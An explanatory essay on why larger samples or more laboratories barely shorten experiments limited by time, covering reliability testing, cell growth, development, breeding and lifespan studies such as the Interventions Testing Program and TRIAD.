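A test can be useful even if nothing fails. If n devices run for T hours, the probability of no failures is e^(−λnT). Setting this to 10% gives the highest hazard that is still compatible with the result at 90% confidence:

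λ = 2.30/(nT)

The standard test of 231 chips for 1,000 hours amounts to 231,000 device-hours. Chen calculates that if no chip fails, the hazard under the test conditions is below 9,968 failures per billion hours. This corresponds to an average lifetime of more than 11 years, although the test lasted only six weeks. No chip was observed for that long, so the figure depends on the hazard staying constant. Chen lists constant hazard among the assumptions engineers should remember or verify.

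Very reliable parts need impractically large tests. NIST mentions memory chips with failure rates in parts per million per thousand hours. To demonstrate a rate of one per million, a manufacturer would have to run 2.3 million chips for 1,000 hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore use accelerated tests, which run parts under harsher conditions than normal use. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* counts an hour at 125 °C as 77 hours at 55 °C. With that factor, about 30,000 chips would be enough.

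### Wear-out

When specimens wear out, their hazard rises with age. Engineers often describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the probability that a specimen survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/α)^β)

The scale α is the time by which 63% of specimens have failed. The shape β determines how the hazard changes with age t, since the hazard is proportional to t^(β−1).

With N independent specimens, the probability that all of them survive to time t is S(t)^N, or exp(−N(t/α)^β). The time to the first failure therefore also follows a Weibull distribution, with the same shape β but with α divided by N^(1/β). Its typical value scales as N^(−1/β).

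| Shape β | How the hazard changes with age | Shortening of the wait with 16 specimens | Specimens needed to shorten it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 16-fold | 10 |
| 2 | Proportional to age | 4-fold | 100 |
| 4 | Proportional to age cubed | 2-fold | 10,000 |
| 10 | Proportional to the ninth power of age | 1.3-fold | 10 billion |

In the bearing example, testing more specimens also saves less time as β rises. Waiting for 10 of 20 specimens to fail takes 24% as long as waiting for 10 of 10 at β = 1, 49% as long at β = 2, and 70% as long at β = 4.

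Even these gains apply only when the team can stop after a fixed number of failures. To observe the median lifetime directly, it must wait for half the specimens to fail, which takes as long with 10,000 specimens as with 100.

Some kinds of failure cannot happen before a certain age. For example, rust may first have to get through a coating. NIST describes a version of the Weibull distribution in which nothing fails before a waiting time μ. The typical first failure among N specimens then comes at about μ + α/N^(1/β), and extra specimens reduce only the second term.

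Counting device-hours can be badly misleading when parts wear out. Suppose a chip has β = 2 and α = 10,000 hours. In the standard test of 231 chips for 1,000 hours, the expected number of failures is 231 × (1,000/10,000)², or 2.31, so there is a 90% chance of seeing at least one. A test of 231,000 chips for one hour has the same number of device-hours, but the expected number of failures is only 0.0023, so there would almost certainly be none.

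### Hazards that grow exponentially

In many animals, the hazard of death grows roughly exponentially during adult life. This is the Gompertz model, h(t) = a·e^(bt), where a is the hazard at the start and b is the rate at which it grows. Adding up the hazard to time t gives (a/b)(e^(bt) − 1). A first death among N animals becomes more likely than not when N times this sum reaches ln 2, which happens at

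t = (1/b) · ln(1 + b·ln 2/(aN))

For a hypothetical animal with a median lifespan of 30 months and a hazard of death that doubles every four months, the median time to the first death is 30 months with one animal, 26 with two and 22 with four. Each doubling of the number of animals shortens the wait by about four months, the hazard's doubling time. With 16 animals the wait is 14.5 months, roughly half the wait with one.

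The pattern changes in much larger groups, where the median wait for the first death is 5.9 months with 100 animals and about one month with 1,000. Unlike a wearing part in the Weibull model, a young animal already has some risk of dying, so in a big enough group a death soon occurs. The hazard hardly rises during such a short wait, so doubling the group again nearly halves the wait, as it would with a constant hazard. But half of the animals will still take more than 30 months to die, however large the group is.

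### What early failures can miss

The first specimens to fail are the weakest, and a team may not learn much about the rest from them. Suppose the first of 10,000 parts fails after 100 hours. By the Weibull scaling, a typical part would last 10,000 hours if β is 2, but only 1,000 hours if β is 4. The team cannot determine β from a single failure. NIST advises that estimates for such distributions are often very inaccurate with fewer than five failures and usually reasonable with ten. But the first ten failures among 10,000 parts all come from the weakest 0.1%, so predicting the life of a typical part from them still requires assuming that the same distribution describes the weakest parts and typical ones.

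Early failures can also have a different cause from later ones. Many products follow a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate is high at first, falls over several weeks or months, stays level for most of the product's life and rises as parts wear out. Manufacturing defects often cause the early peak. If 1% of a batch of chips have a defect that makes them fail within weeks, about the first 100 failures in a test of 10,000 chips will be defective ones. Testing a million chips would measure the defect rate very precisely, but would reveal no more about how long a sound chip lasts.

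NIST recommends analysing each cause of failure separately. When a unit fails from a different cause, the analyst treats it as having survived up to that moment. This keeps defective chips from distorting the estimate for sound ones, but the team still has to wait for some sound chips to fail.

Stopping early can save time when failures have a single cause. In "sudden death" testing, engineers run bearings in groups and stop each group at its first failure. GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* reports that this takes a third or a quarter of the time needed to run every bearing to failure. Vlcek and colleagues simulated tests of 30,960 bearings and found that engineers could save up to 40% of the time with a simpler approach, removing bearings that reached the expected median life and ending the test after a set number of failures. Sudden death testing was no more efficient.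 The precision of the estimated life again depended on how many bearings failed rather than how many were tested.

### Precision and the time an effect takes

Larger samples can reveal an effect earlier because they make smaller differences detectable. Suppose a treatment slows tumour growth in mice, and the average difference between treated and untreated mice grows steadily from zero. If individual mice vary by the same amount throughout, the random error in the average falls with the square root of the group size. An effect that is detectable after 12 months with 25 mice per group would then be detectable after six months with 100 and after three with 400.

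Larger groups let the team detect a smaller effect, but the tumours don't respond any sooner. That smaller effect may not be the one the team cares about, and the team has to assume that the difference will keep growing. If the treatment does nothing for the first four months, adding mice can't reveal an effect before then.

In ageing research, studying young animals instead of waiting for them to grow old would take impractically many animals. Suppose a drug given from birth to the invented animal reduces b, the rate at which the hazard grows, by 10%. It lowers the hazard by about 40% at 30 months of age, but by less than 2% at one month. The number of deaths needed to detect an effect rises roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a study of one-month-olds would need about 900 times as many deaths as a study of 30-month-olds. One-month-olds also die at about 1/150 the rate, so over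 an observation period of the same length, the study would need some 140,000 times as many animals.

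## Cell growth, development and breeding

Experiments that grow cells, mature tissues or breed animals or plants have to wait for changes to accumulate, so adding specimens barely shortens them. The wait depends on how fast a cell divides, how fast a species' embryos develop, or how soon an organism can reproduce. Researchers have shortened many of these waits, mostly by switching to an organism that develops or reproduces faster, or by skipping part of the process.

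### Doubling times

If every cell keeps dividing, growing a population from N₀ cells to N cells takes

t = T_d × log₂(N/N₀)

where T_d is the doubling time. Going from one edited cell to a billion takes log₂(10⁹), or about 30 doublings. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, gives doubling times of about 20 minutes for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about a day for human cells.

| Cells | Doubling time | Time from one cell to a billion |
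|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | About 20 hours | 25 days |
| Human cells | About a day | A month |

The bacterial figures assume good conditions. *Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) lists a doubling time of 27 minutes for one *E. coli* strain, which raises the ten hours to nearly fourteen. Cells also pause after rough handling and slow down when they run short of food or space.

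Growing one cell into a billion takes about 30 doublings, and sharing the work among laboratories doesn't reduce that number. At the start there is only one cell, so a second laboratory has nothing to grow. After ten doublings there are about a thousand cells, and a thousand laboratories could take one each. To reach a billion between them, each would have to grow its cell into about a million, which takes another 20 doublings. The total is the same because the cells in a single flask already divide in parallel.

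A team that needs a uniform population of edited cells starts from a single cell, because separately edited cells may carry different edits. This takes ten more doublings than starting from a thousand cells. The team can save time by growing fewer cells. If a measurement works on a thousand human cells instead of a billion, the wait falls from a month to ten days.

### A week of cloning

DNA cloning is a routine part of molecular biology, and McCarty says it takes up to a week. Researchers copy a piece of DNA, join it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria duplicate) and put the plasmid into bacteria. They then grow colonies, pick one, grow more of it, and check the sequence.

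In an invented but ordinary timetable, a team starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and by 9 a.m. on Friday has colonies of the strain it wants to experiment on, with a checked plasmid inside. Over those four days, bacteria grow for 16 hours three times and twice need an hour to recover after taking up DNA.

| Where the time goes | Hours |
|---|---|
| Bacterial growth | 50 |
| Reactions that copy and join DNA | 3 |
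| Work at the bench | 4 |
| Sending the plasmid away for sequencing | 23 |
| Finished cultures waiting for someone to arrive | 16 |
| Total | 96 |

Growth takes 52% of the calendar time. Without the sequencing and the idle cultures, its share would be 88%. *High-cell-density cultivation of Vibrio natriegens in a low-chloride chemically defined medium* gives a similar figure of up to 90% of experimental time. Applying that 90% to the whole week would overlook 39 hours that have nothing to do with biology.

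A robot that worked through the night could save up to 16 of those hours, and a sequencer in the building could save most of the other 23. Outside services are getting faster too. Malina, in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, mentions a company that sequences plasmids overnight for $15, but complains that contract laboratories can take days to quote a price. Even if sequencing, idle time and bench work took no time, growth and reactions would still take 53 hours, so the week's work could go at most 1.8 times as fast.

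Faster bacteria would raise that limit. *Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology* describes a trial in which the experimenters took frozen cells out at 9 a.m., added a plasmid, waited 45 minutes and spread the cells on plates at about 10 a.m. Tiny colonies were visible by 3.30 p.m. The experimenters picked one at 4.30 p.m. and had a dense culture by the next morning. With *E. coli*, they would normally have had to leave the plates overnight before picking a colony.

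The team in the invented timetable would gain nothing from this on its first night. It plates its cells at 3 p.m. on Monday, so the colonies would be ready at about 9.30 p.m., but nobody would use them until morning. To benefit, the team would have to rearrange the week or run a night shift.

*Vibrio natriegens* also has drawbacks. According to Brückner and colleagues, standard methods yield at most about a million colonies per microgram of plasmid, against up to a billion for *E. coli*. The lower yield hardly matters for cloning one gene, but it rules out some experiments that test very large collections of variants. The bacterium needs salt in its medium and more than twice as much oxygen as *E. coli*. It also uses some codons at different rates, so genes designed for *E. coli* may need rewriting. In one two-litre reactor, extra oxygen produced more bacteria but little more protein. Faster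 growth is therefore a clearer advantage for laboratories waiting for colonies to grow than for factories.

Some experiments can skip growing cells. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) doubles a piece of DNA in a few minutes at most, so 30 doublings take an hour or two. Cell-free protein synthesis then uses an extract of broken cells to make protein from that DNA, usually within hours. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used this method for automated experiments. Researchers still have to grow cells for the extract, but one batch can supply many experiments. But the reaction soon slows and stops, and it cannot show whether a living cell would tolerate the protein.

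### Why human tissue matures slowly

When stem cells turn into nerve or heart cells in a dish, they keep roughly to the schedule of their own species. Motor neurons take a few days to form in mice and two to three weeks in humans, and *What does time mean in development?* reports that the difference persists in cells grown from stem cells. Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, report that human cells develop two to three times more slowly than mouse cells in early embryos and about ten times more slowly as neurons mature. They cite transplants into mouse brains in which mouse neurons matured in four weeks but human neurons took nine months. Since the human cells didn't speed up to match the mouse brain, most of the delay must come from inside the cells.

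Brain organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, develop slowly for the same reason. *Brain organoid protocols and limitations* reports a comparison of gene activity in which organoids younger than 250 days matched the brain before birth. Organoids of 250 to 300 days, close to the length of a pregnancy, matched the transition around birth.

A team led by Paola Arlotta at Harvard has followed the process for much longer. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) reports that some of its organoids survived for nearly six years. The team estimated their age from chemical marks on the DNA, using models trained on human tissue, and the estimates matched their time in culture. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the organoids began to lose neuronal signals after about a year, a problem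 the team addressed by growing a new set in a different medium. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher who was not involved, said that protein levels would measure age better than gene activity, and that nobody is excited about keeping organoids for so long.

The team also mixed progenitor cells, which give rise to neurons, from nine-month-old and 15-day-old organoids. Within two weeks the older cells had skipped early steps and produced cell types that normally appear at two months, as though they retained a record of the time they had already spent developing.

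Laboratories could therefore do some of the waiting in advance, and they already freeze partly developed cells. Xu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide CRISPR screen identifies Menin and SUZ12 as regulators*, could freeze neural progenitors on day 20, in vials of about ten million. A later experiment can start from such a vial and save 20 days, unless whatever it tests has to act earlier. Cells from a new patient, or the original stem cells with a new mutation, would still need the full 20 days.

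### Attempts to hasten development

The difference in developmental speed between species seems to come partly from the speed of ordinary chemical reactions in the cell. In embryos, a cycle of gene activity called the segmentation clock times the formation of the segments that become the spine. *Cross-species comparisons and in vitro models to study tempo in development* gives its period as about 30 minutes in zebrafish, two to three hours in mice and five to six hours in humans. *The stem cell zoo for comparative studies of developmental tempo* compared up to seven mammals and found that the period correlated with the speed of reactions such as the breakdown of a key protein, but not with body weight.

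In *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors*, Nakanoh, Stamataki and colleagues (2026) measured how long proteins last. Across 3,402 proteins comparable between the species, the typical half-life was about 1.5 times as long in human cells. Mouse cells also made protein about twice as fast and had more active proteasomes, the structures that break proteins down. When the team made human cells produce more of one proteasome part, a larger share had become neurons by days 6 and 8. A drug that inhibited proteasomes slowed mouse cells down, but it also harmed them, so that result is harder to interpret.

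A 1.5-fold difference in protein lifetimes does not by itself explain a tenfold difference in how long neurons take to mature. Ciceri and colleagues found that proteins controlling which genes a cell can use also slow maturation. Human neurons lose some of these proteins slowly, and until they do, the genes for mature functions stay partly switched off. The team blocked one of these proteins, EZH2, for eight days while the cells were still progenitors. At day 35, maturation genes in the resulting neurons were about as active as in untreated neurons at day 50.

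Xu and colleagues searched the whole genome for genes whose loss speeds up an early stage of nerve development. They identified two, which also affected other tissues. Untreated heart cells were all beating by about day 9. Cells given a drug against either target began beating by day 8, and those given both drugs began by day 7.

These treatments made development about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, a gain far smaller than the difference in speed between human and mouse neurons. Nobody has shown that EZH2 inhibition would produce the same gain in transplanted human neurons, which need nine months, but even if it did, the wait would still be more than six months. Changing cells' metabolism may also speed maturation. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reviews work in which human neurons matured faster when researchers boosted the activity of mitochondria,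 which supply cells with energy.

Tissue made to mature faster may also differ from tissue that matured normally. In organoids, blocking EZH2 reduced the number of neurons of the brain's upper layers and made astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, appear early. In flat cultures, it switched on some genes that were inactive in untreated neurons at both day 35 and day 50. Arlotta asks whether accelerated development would produce the same brain. Some differences might not matter in a drug screen, but they might in a study of how a disorder alters the sequence of development.

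### Generation times

Breeding experiments have to wait for each generation to mature. The values below are rounded textbook figures, except the one for wheat, which is based on the two to three generations a year that breeders get in an ordinary glasshouse.

| Organism | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode *C. elegans* | 3–4 days | 5 weeks |
| Fruit fly | 10 days | 14 weeks |
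| Thale cress | 6–8 weeks | 14–18 months |
| Mouse | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Wheat, in a glasshouse | 4–6 months | 3–5 years |
| Norway spruce | 20 years or more | 200 years or more |

A thousand laboratories could breed a thousand families of mice at once, but each would still have to wait for one generation to mature before breeding the next. Flies and worms reproduce faster than mice, which explains why geneticists do so much of their work on them. But a result in flies may not hold in mice, so the quicker experiment often comes before the slower one instead of replacing it.

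### Moving a mutation between mouse strains

Backcrossing is the traditional way to move a mutation from one strain of mice into another while keeping as little as possible of the first strain's other DNA. A team mates a carrier with a mouse of the desired strain, picks offspring that carry the mutation, mates them with the desired strain again, and repeats. On average each cross halves the unwanted DNA, which leaves (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, after ten generations. DNA close to the mutation is harder to remove because it tends to be inherited with the mutation. Even after ten generations, some 20 million DNA letters on each side of the mutation may still come from the first strain.

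Pregnancy takes three weeks and a newborn needs about seven weeks to mature. The tenth generation is therefore born after about 3 + 9 × 10 = 93 weeks and can breed after about 100.

Marker-assisted backcrossing halves this to about five generations, or 50 weeks. The team reads DNA markers across each carrier's genome and breeds from the carriers that kept the least unwanted DNA. A larger laboratory can save time by testing more carriers, but the returns diminish rapidly. Second-generation carriers still have one copy of the old strain's DNA at about 50% of the genome on average. A rough calculation from the size and number of mouse chromosomes gives a standard deviation of nine percentage points. The best of 20 carriers would be at about 33%, and the best of 1,000 at about 21%. An average carrier one generation later would be at 25%, so testing even 1,000 carriers saves little more than one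 generation, or ten weeks.

Editing an embryo of the desired strain makes the series of crosses unnecessary. The team injects gene-editing tools into fertilised eggs and transfers the embryos to foster mothers, which give birth three weeks later. These founders may carry the edit in only some of their cells, so the team usually breeds them once. The first pups with the edit in every cell arrive after about 3 + 7 + 3 = 13 weeks, compared with 93 for the tenth backcross generation. Injecting more eggs makes it more likely that at least one founder has the right edit, but it does not shorten pregnancy.

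The method can also cut the genome in the wrong place, and it is less reliable for long insertions. Above all, the team has to know which DNA change it wants. Backcrossing can transfer a trait before anyone has found the gene responsible, as long as the team can recognise the animals that carry it.

### Speed breeding

Plant breeders have shortened generations by changing the plants' growing conditions and harvesting the seed early. Watson, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding*, gave crops 22 hours of light a day. According to a summary by Plantae, a website for plant scientists, the plants flowered in about half the usual time and produced four to six generations a year instead of two to three. A typical regime in *Conventional and Molecular Techniques from Simple Breeding to Speed Breeding* combines the long days with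 bright light and temperatures of 22 °C by day and 17 °C by night.

The gain is useful because breeders of crops such as wheat need several generations after a cross to obtain a uniform line. Each round of self-pollination halves the share of the genome where a plant carries two different versions, so six rounds reduce it to 1/64 of its starting value. *Faster, Smarter, Precise* (2026) counts one generation a year in the field, so six generations take six years there. They take two to three years in an ordinary glasshouse and 12 to 18 months with speed breeding.

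Recent work has extended the method. *Rapid generation advancement in soybean* (2026) describes a fast-cycling barley line that completes a generation in 63 days instead of 84, and lighting for spring wheat that might allow more than seven generations a year. Soybeans were harder to speed up because they need long nights to flower. One protocol gives them 22 hours of light a day only after flowering, and reportedly achieves six generations a year, compared with one to three by standard methods.

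Speed breeding takes a lot of electricity, though the same review mentions a wheat system that uses 80% less energy for lighting. Plantae's *Speed breeding* reports that accelerated plants produce about as much seed as conventional ones. But breeders learn little from a plant grown under lamps about how it will yield in a dry summer or resist a local disease, so they still have to test the finished lines in the field, usually over several seasons. With more fields, they can test more lines and more locations in the same year, but they still have to wait until next year to test them in that year's weather.

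### When the generations are the experiment

Shortcuts that skip generations don't help in studying what happens over many generations. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor to watch them evolve. Each day, laboratory staff move 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in log₂(100), or about 6.6, generations. The populations have passed 75,000 generations, which takes 31 years at this rate.

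After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. If this had required only one rare mutation, a thousand populations would probably have produced it much sooner. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, and his colleague Zachary Blount used them to restart evolution from different points. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. More populations would shorten the wait for each mutation, but a useful mutation still takes many generations to spread before most of the population can build on it.

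Blount could also use frozen samples to start at generation 20,000, without repeating the eight years of transfers. But someone had to run the experiment for those eight years first, and nobody could have known in advance which samples would matter.

Even here, biology sets only part of the calendar time. Brückner and colleagues' figures imply a doubling time of about 55 minutes for a laboratory strain of *E. coli* in a simple glucose medium. At that rate, the day's 6.6 generations take six hours, and the bacteria go without food for most of the day. A robot that transferred them three times a day could reach 75,000 generations in about ten years. But the bacteria would then hardly ever starve, so the experiment would no longer show how they evolve under a daily cycle of feast and famine.

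## Ageing studies and other experiments that last a lifetime

To test more quickly whether a drug lengthens life, researchers can start with old animals, switch to a shorter-lived species or measure something that changes before death. Each shortcut has given the right answer for some drugs and the wrong one for others.

### What three sites add

The Interventions Testing Program (ITP) tests each drug at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. All three breed their mice from the same two hybrid parent lines. As Harrison, Strong and colleagues explain in *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* (2009), every mouse is genetically unique but a full sibling of all the others, so a result is less likely to reflect a disease peculiar to one inbred strain. The programme uses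 enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in mean lifespan, even if one site supplies no data. The 2021 cohort had about 150 mice of each sex on each drug and about 290 untreated ones.

Strong and colleagues pooled the results from that cohort's sites and found that three of its six drugs (epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone) lengthened the median life of males by 5 to 9%. Pooling was needed because the gain from epicatechin was not statistically significant at any single site, and the gains from the other two were significant at only one site each. Even the pooled evidence for epicatechin is weak. Testing six drugs in two sexes makes twelve comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce 0.6 apparent effects on average.

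A single site with three times as many mice would have the same statistical power as three sites, but anything unusual about that site could skew the results. Three treatments seemed to shorten the lives of females in a study by Korstanje, Strong and colleagues (2026), *Astaxanthin, meclizine, mitoglitazone, pioglitazone, alpha-ketoglutarate, mifepristone, methotrexate, and atorvastatin-telmisartan do not increase lifespan*. But the untreated females at the Jackson Laboratory had lived unusually long, which made the treated ones look worse. When the team reanalysed the other two sites alone, astaxanthin no longer seemed harmful, though mitoglitazone and pioglitazone still did.

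The mice in the 2021 cohort got their first doses at seven months of age, and the results appeared roughly three and a half years later. For about 28 of those 42 months, the team was waiting for nine in ten of the untreated mice to die. The other 14 months were spent following the last survivors, analysing the data and publishing the results. Faster analysis could shorten that last stage. Using thirty sites instead of three, with more mice, would let the programme detect a change in lifespan of about 3% instead of 10%, but it would take just as long.

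A much larger study could in principle stop early, since it would collect enough deaths while most of the mice were still alive, but it could miss effects that appear only late in life. In the 2021 cohort, epicatechin and halofuginone made no difference to survival until the second half of life, whereas the benefit of mitoglitazone came earlier and then faded. An analysis at midlife would have shown a benefit from mitoglitazone and missed the other two, however many mice the sites had used.

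### How much a larger programme would help

By the 2021 cohort, the ITP had tested 66 agents, and 17 had lengthened life in at least one sex. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) estimate in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that only about 15% of agents succeed at the first dose tested. In the latest results, from Korstanje and colleagues, none of the eleven treatments lengthened life, although three of the drugs had done so before at other doses or when started at younger ages.

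The programme starts a new cohort every year. If each cohort contains six drugs, each with a 15% chance of success, a cohort has a 62% chance of including at least one that works, and the first success comes on average about seven months after the first cohort's results. Testing hundreds of drugs at once, or having a perfect method of choosing them, could save those seven months but would not shorten the test itself.

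Capacity matters much more for rarer successes. Rapamycin, a drug used to prevent transplant rejection, is the only single drug so far to lengthen median lifespan by more than 20% in both sexes. If one candidate in 66 is that good, a programme testing six a year would find one on average ten years after its first results. Testing sixty a year would cut that average to eight months. The one-in-66 rate comes from a single success, so the actual time saved could be much larger or smaller.

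Better candidates would have a similar effect. Austad and colleagues mention a study in which autonomous AI agents searched millions of molecular profiles for ways to slow ageing. Nobody yet knows whether the resulting candidates lengthen life.

A larger programme could also test several doses of each drug at the same time. In the 2021 cohort, forskolin lengthened the median life of males by about 8%, but the result was not statistically significant, and Strong and colleagues suggest that other doses might work better. The ITP can find out only by running another cohort. With three times as many mice on forskolin, it could have tested three doses the first time.

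### Starting with old mice

The ITP's experiment with rapamycin showed, partly by accident, that a team can avoid some of the wait by starting treatment in older mice. The programme had planned to treat younger mice, but too little of the drug survived being mixed into food. By the time engineers developed a protective coating, the mice were 600 days old, and the team started treatment anyway.

Harrison and colleagues found that rapamycin raised mean lifespan by 9% in male mice and 13% in females. It raised life expectancy remaining at day 600 by 28% in males and 38% in females. At least twelve other groups have since studied rapamycin in mice, and *Bench to bedside* (2026) calls it the most reproducible of the compounds tested against ageing.

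Nine in ten of the untreated mice had died by about 1,090 days of age, about 16 months after treatment began. In the 2021 cohort, where treatment began at seven months of age, the equivalent wait was 28 months. A laboratory that keeps old mice in stock could therefore get an answer about a year sooner. Someone still has to raise the mice, but they can do this before the drug has been thought of.

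A weakness of this design is that the groups can come to differ before treatment starts. At Michigan and Texas, the mice that would later get rapamycin ate slightly different food from the controls for their first 600 days, and at Texas fewer of the males in the rapamycin group died during that time. Harrison and colleagues could not rule out that these differences explained some of the benefit in males at those two sites. At the Jackson Laboratory, both groups had eaten the same food, and rapamycin still lengthened life.

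The experiment also could not show what rapamycin would do if mice took it from youth. A second group had taken the drug from 270 days of age, but only 51% of the females and 68% of the males in that group had died by publication. Their survival was already clearly better, but it was too early to measure by how much. *Longevity, aging and rapamycin* reports no obvious difference in the size of the effect between the two starting ages.

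Other drugs give worse results when started late. According to Austad and colleagues, acarbose, a diabetes drug that slows digestion, gives about half its usual benefit after a late start. Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, has no significant effect on the lifespan of females that take it throughout adulthood but shortens the lives of those that start at 16 months. Mitoglitazone lengthened males' lives when started at seven months but not when started later. A team that tests only old mice would therefore reject some drugs that work in younger ones, and it would learn nothing about harm to growth or fertility.

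### Two colonies of monkeys

Design mistakes are especially serious when an experiment lasts decades. Eating less lengthens the lives of most laboratory rodents, and two American teams tested whether it does the same for rhesus monkeys. The National Institute on Aging (NIA) began a study in 1987 that grew to 121 monkeys, and the University of Wisconsin began one in 1989 that grew to 76. Both gave the monkeys on restricted diets about 30% less food.

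In Wisconsin, monkeys on the normal diet died at almost twice the rate of the restricted ones, but at the NIA, restriction made no significant difference to survival. *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017) compared the two studies using data up to July 2015. By then the NIA study had been running for 28 years, and 38% of the monkeys that had entered its younger groups were still alive.

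Several differences between the two studies might explain their conflicting results. Wisconsin's control monkeys could eat as much as they liked during the day and weighed about 18% more than captive rhesus monkeys usually do. The NIA gave its controls measured rations, and its control females did not weigh significantly more than its restricted females. If the NIA's controls were already eating moderately, restricting food further would have helped less. Sucrose made up 45% of the carbohydrate in Wisconsin's food but less than 7% in the NIA's. Endometriosis, a disease of the womb lining that is common in captive monkeys that have never given birth, killed 12 of the 44 females in the NIA's younger groups but 2 of Wisconsin's 30.

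Researchers cannot tell from two colonies which of these differences mattered. More colonies in the 1980s could have helped, for instance with one fed Wisconsin's recipe in the NIA's rations and another fed the NIA's recipe in Wisconsin's. They would have taken as long as the originals but run at the same time. Settling the question today would mean starting again with young animals, whose median lifespan in captivity is about 26 years. Austad and colleagues argue that drug development should not have to wait for that answer.

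### Dogs and people

In the Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs (TRIAD), which is now under way, veterinarians give healthy pet dogs rapamycin or a placebo. According to the Colorado Veterinary Medical Association's *Can Rapamycin Slow Aging in Dogs?*, the dogs must be at least seven years old and weigh 44 to 120 pounds, and each takes part for three years. Large dogs suit the trial because they tend to age faster than small ones. If the trial reaches its planned size, it will have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan.

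Urban Dog's *Dogs Wanted for The Dog Aging Project's TRIAD Program* reports that enrolment began in 2021 and that the researchers hoped to complete it by the end of 2026, which would let the trial finish by 2029. Texas A&M, one of the universities involved, counted 170 of a planned 580 dogs, at 20 sites. The first two dogs have completed their three years. Coleman (2025) wrote in *Scientific Results* that the trial had no results yet. It was still running in September 2026.

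On this schedule, TRIAD will take about eight years, although each dog takes part for only three. With enough clinics and money to enroll all 580 dogs in the first year, the researchers could have finished in about four years. The ITP breeds its animals to order, so extra sites would not speed it up in this way.

Austad and colleagues expect that proving a drug slows ageing in people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a trial could be shorter if researchers counted diseases as well as deaths. Scientists have proposed doing this with metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in the Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted a combined outcome, in which researchers count the first of several common illnesses of old age that each participant develops. After nearly a decade of appeals, nobody has provided the roughly $50 million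 the trial needs.

The combined outcome saves time because the events are more frequent. If 2% of volunteers die each year but 6% either die or develop one of the illnesses, the trial collects the same number of events in a third of the time. However, a drug that prevented only heart attacks would also lower the count, even if it did not slow ageing.

Measures of function in mice can also mislead about lifespan. Acarbose slows the loss of grip strength and balance in both sexes, but it lengthens males' lives by 22% and females' by only 5%. Someone who predicted lifespan from grip strength could greatly overestimate how much the drug lengthens females' lives.

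### Shorter-lived animals

Researchers can also test drugs in animals that age faster. The lifespans below are approximate, and the mouse figures are medians from the ITP's 2021 control groups.

| Animal | Typical lifespan in captivity |
|---|---|
| Nematode *C. elegans* | 2–3 weeks |
| Fruit fly | 2 months |
| Turquoise killifish | 4–6 months |
| ITP mouse | 26 months (males), 29 months (females) |
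| Large dog | 10–12 years |
| Rhesus monkey | 26 years |

The NIA also runs a programme that tests compounds on worms. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* reports that its laboratories spent nearly two years making their results reproducible. By December 2024, they had tested 77 compounds in about 731,000 animal assays, and 27 had lengthened life in at least one strain. Austad and colleagues describe a larger project that aims to test a million treatments on worms in a few years for less than $5 million.

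Nobody knows how often a drug that works in worms also works in mice. Rapamycin lengthens life in both. Dichloroacetate lengthened the lives of worms and flies but had no significant effect on lifespan in the ITP's 2021 cohort of mice. Worm tests can also miss useful drugs. Acarbose, for example, acts on digestion in the mammalian gut, and worms have no clear equivalent.

The turquoise killifish, which lives in African pools that dry up every year, is a vertebrate, with a brain and an immune system more like ours. Results from killifish have misled researchers too. In 2006, Dario Valenzano and colleagues reported that resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, lengthened the fish's median life by more than half at the highest dose. Resveratrol did not lengthen life in mice when the ITP tested it.

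A change of mouse strain can shorten a lifespan study. Zhavoronkov and colleagues give median lifespans ranging from 251 days for females of one inbred strain to 964 for females of another. But the short-lived strain, AKR/J, is prone to leukaemia, so a drug could lengthen its life simply by preventing leukaemia. The ITP's mixed mice only partly avoid this problem, since about 80% of them die of cancer. To show that rapamycin does more than prevent cancer, researchers examined mice at 22 months and found that nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue damage were less common in treated animals, with a statistically significant difference for five.

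### Clocks and other early measurements

Ageing studies would be much shorter if researchers could measure a drug's effect on ageing within months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that rapid progress requires reliable biomarkers of human ageing. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age or risk of death from chemical marks on DNA called methyl groups. Their developers look for sites where these marks change with age and combine those sites into a formula.

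Austad and colleagues compare such a clock to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone. To learn whether a drug slows ageing, researchers would have to read the clock twice, far enough apart for treated and untreated people to show a difference, which could take years. Austad and colleagues would prefer a speedometer, which they call an aging rate indicator. This is a measurement that differs between normal and slow-ageing animals of the same age.

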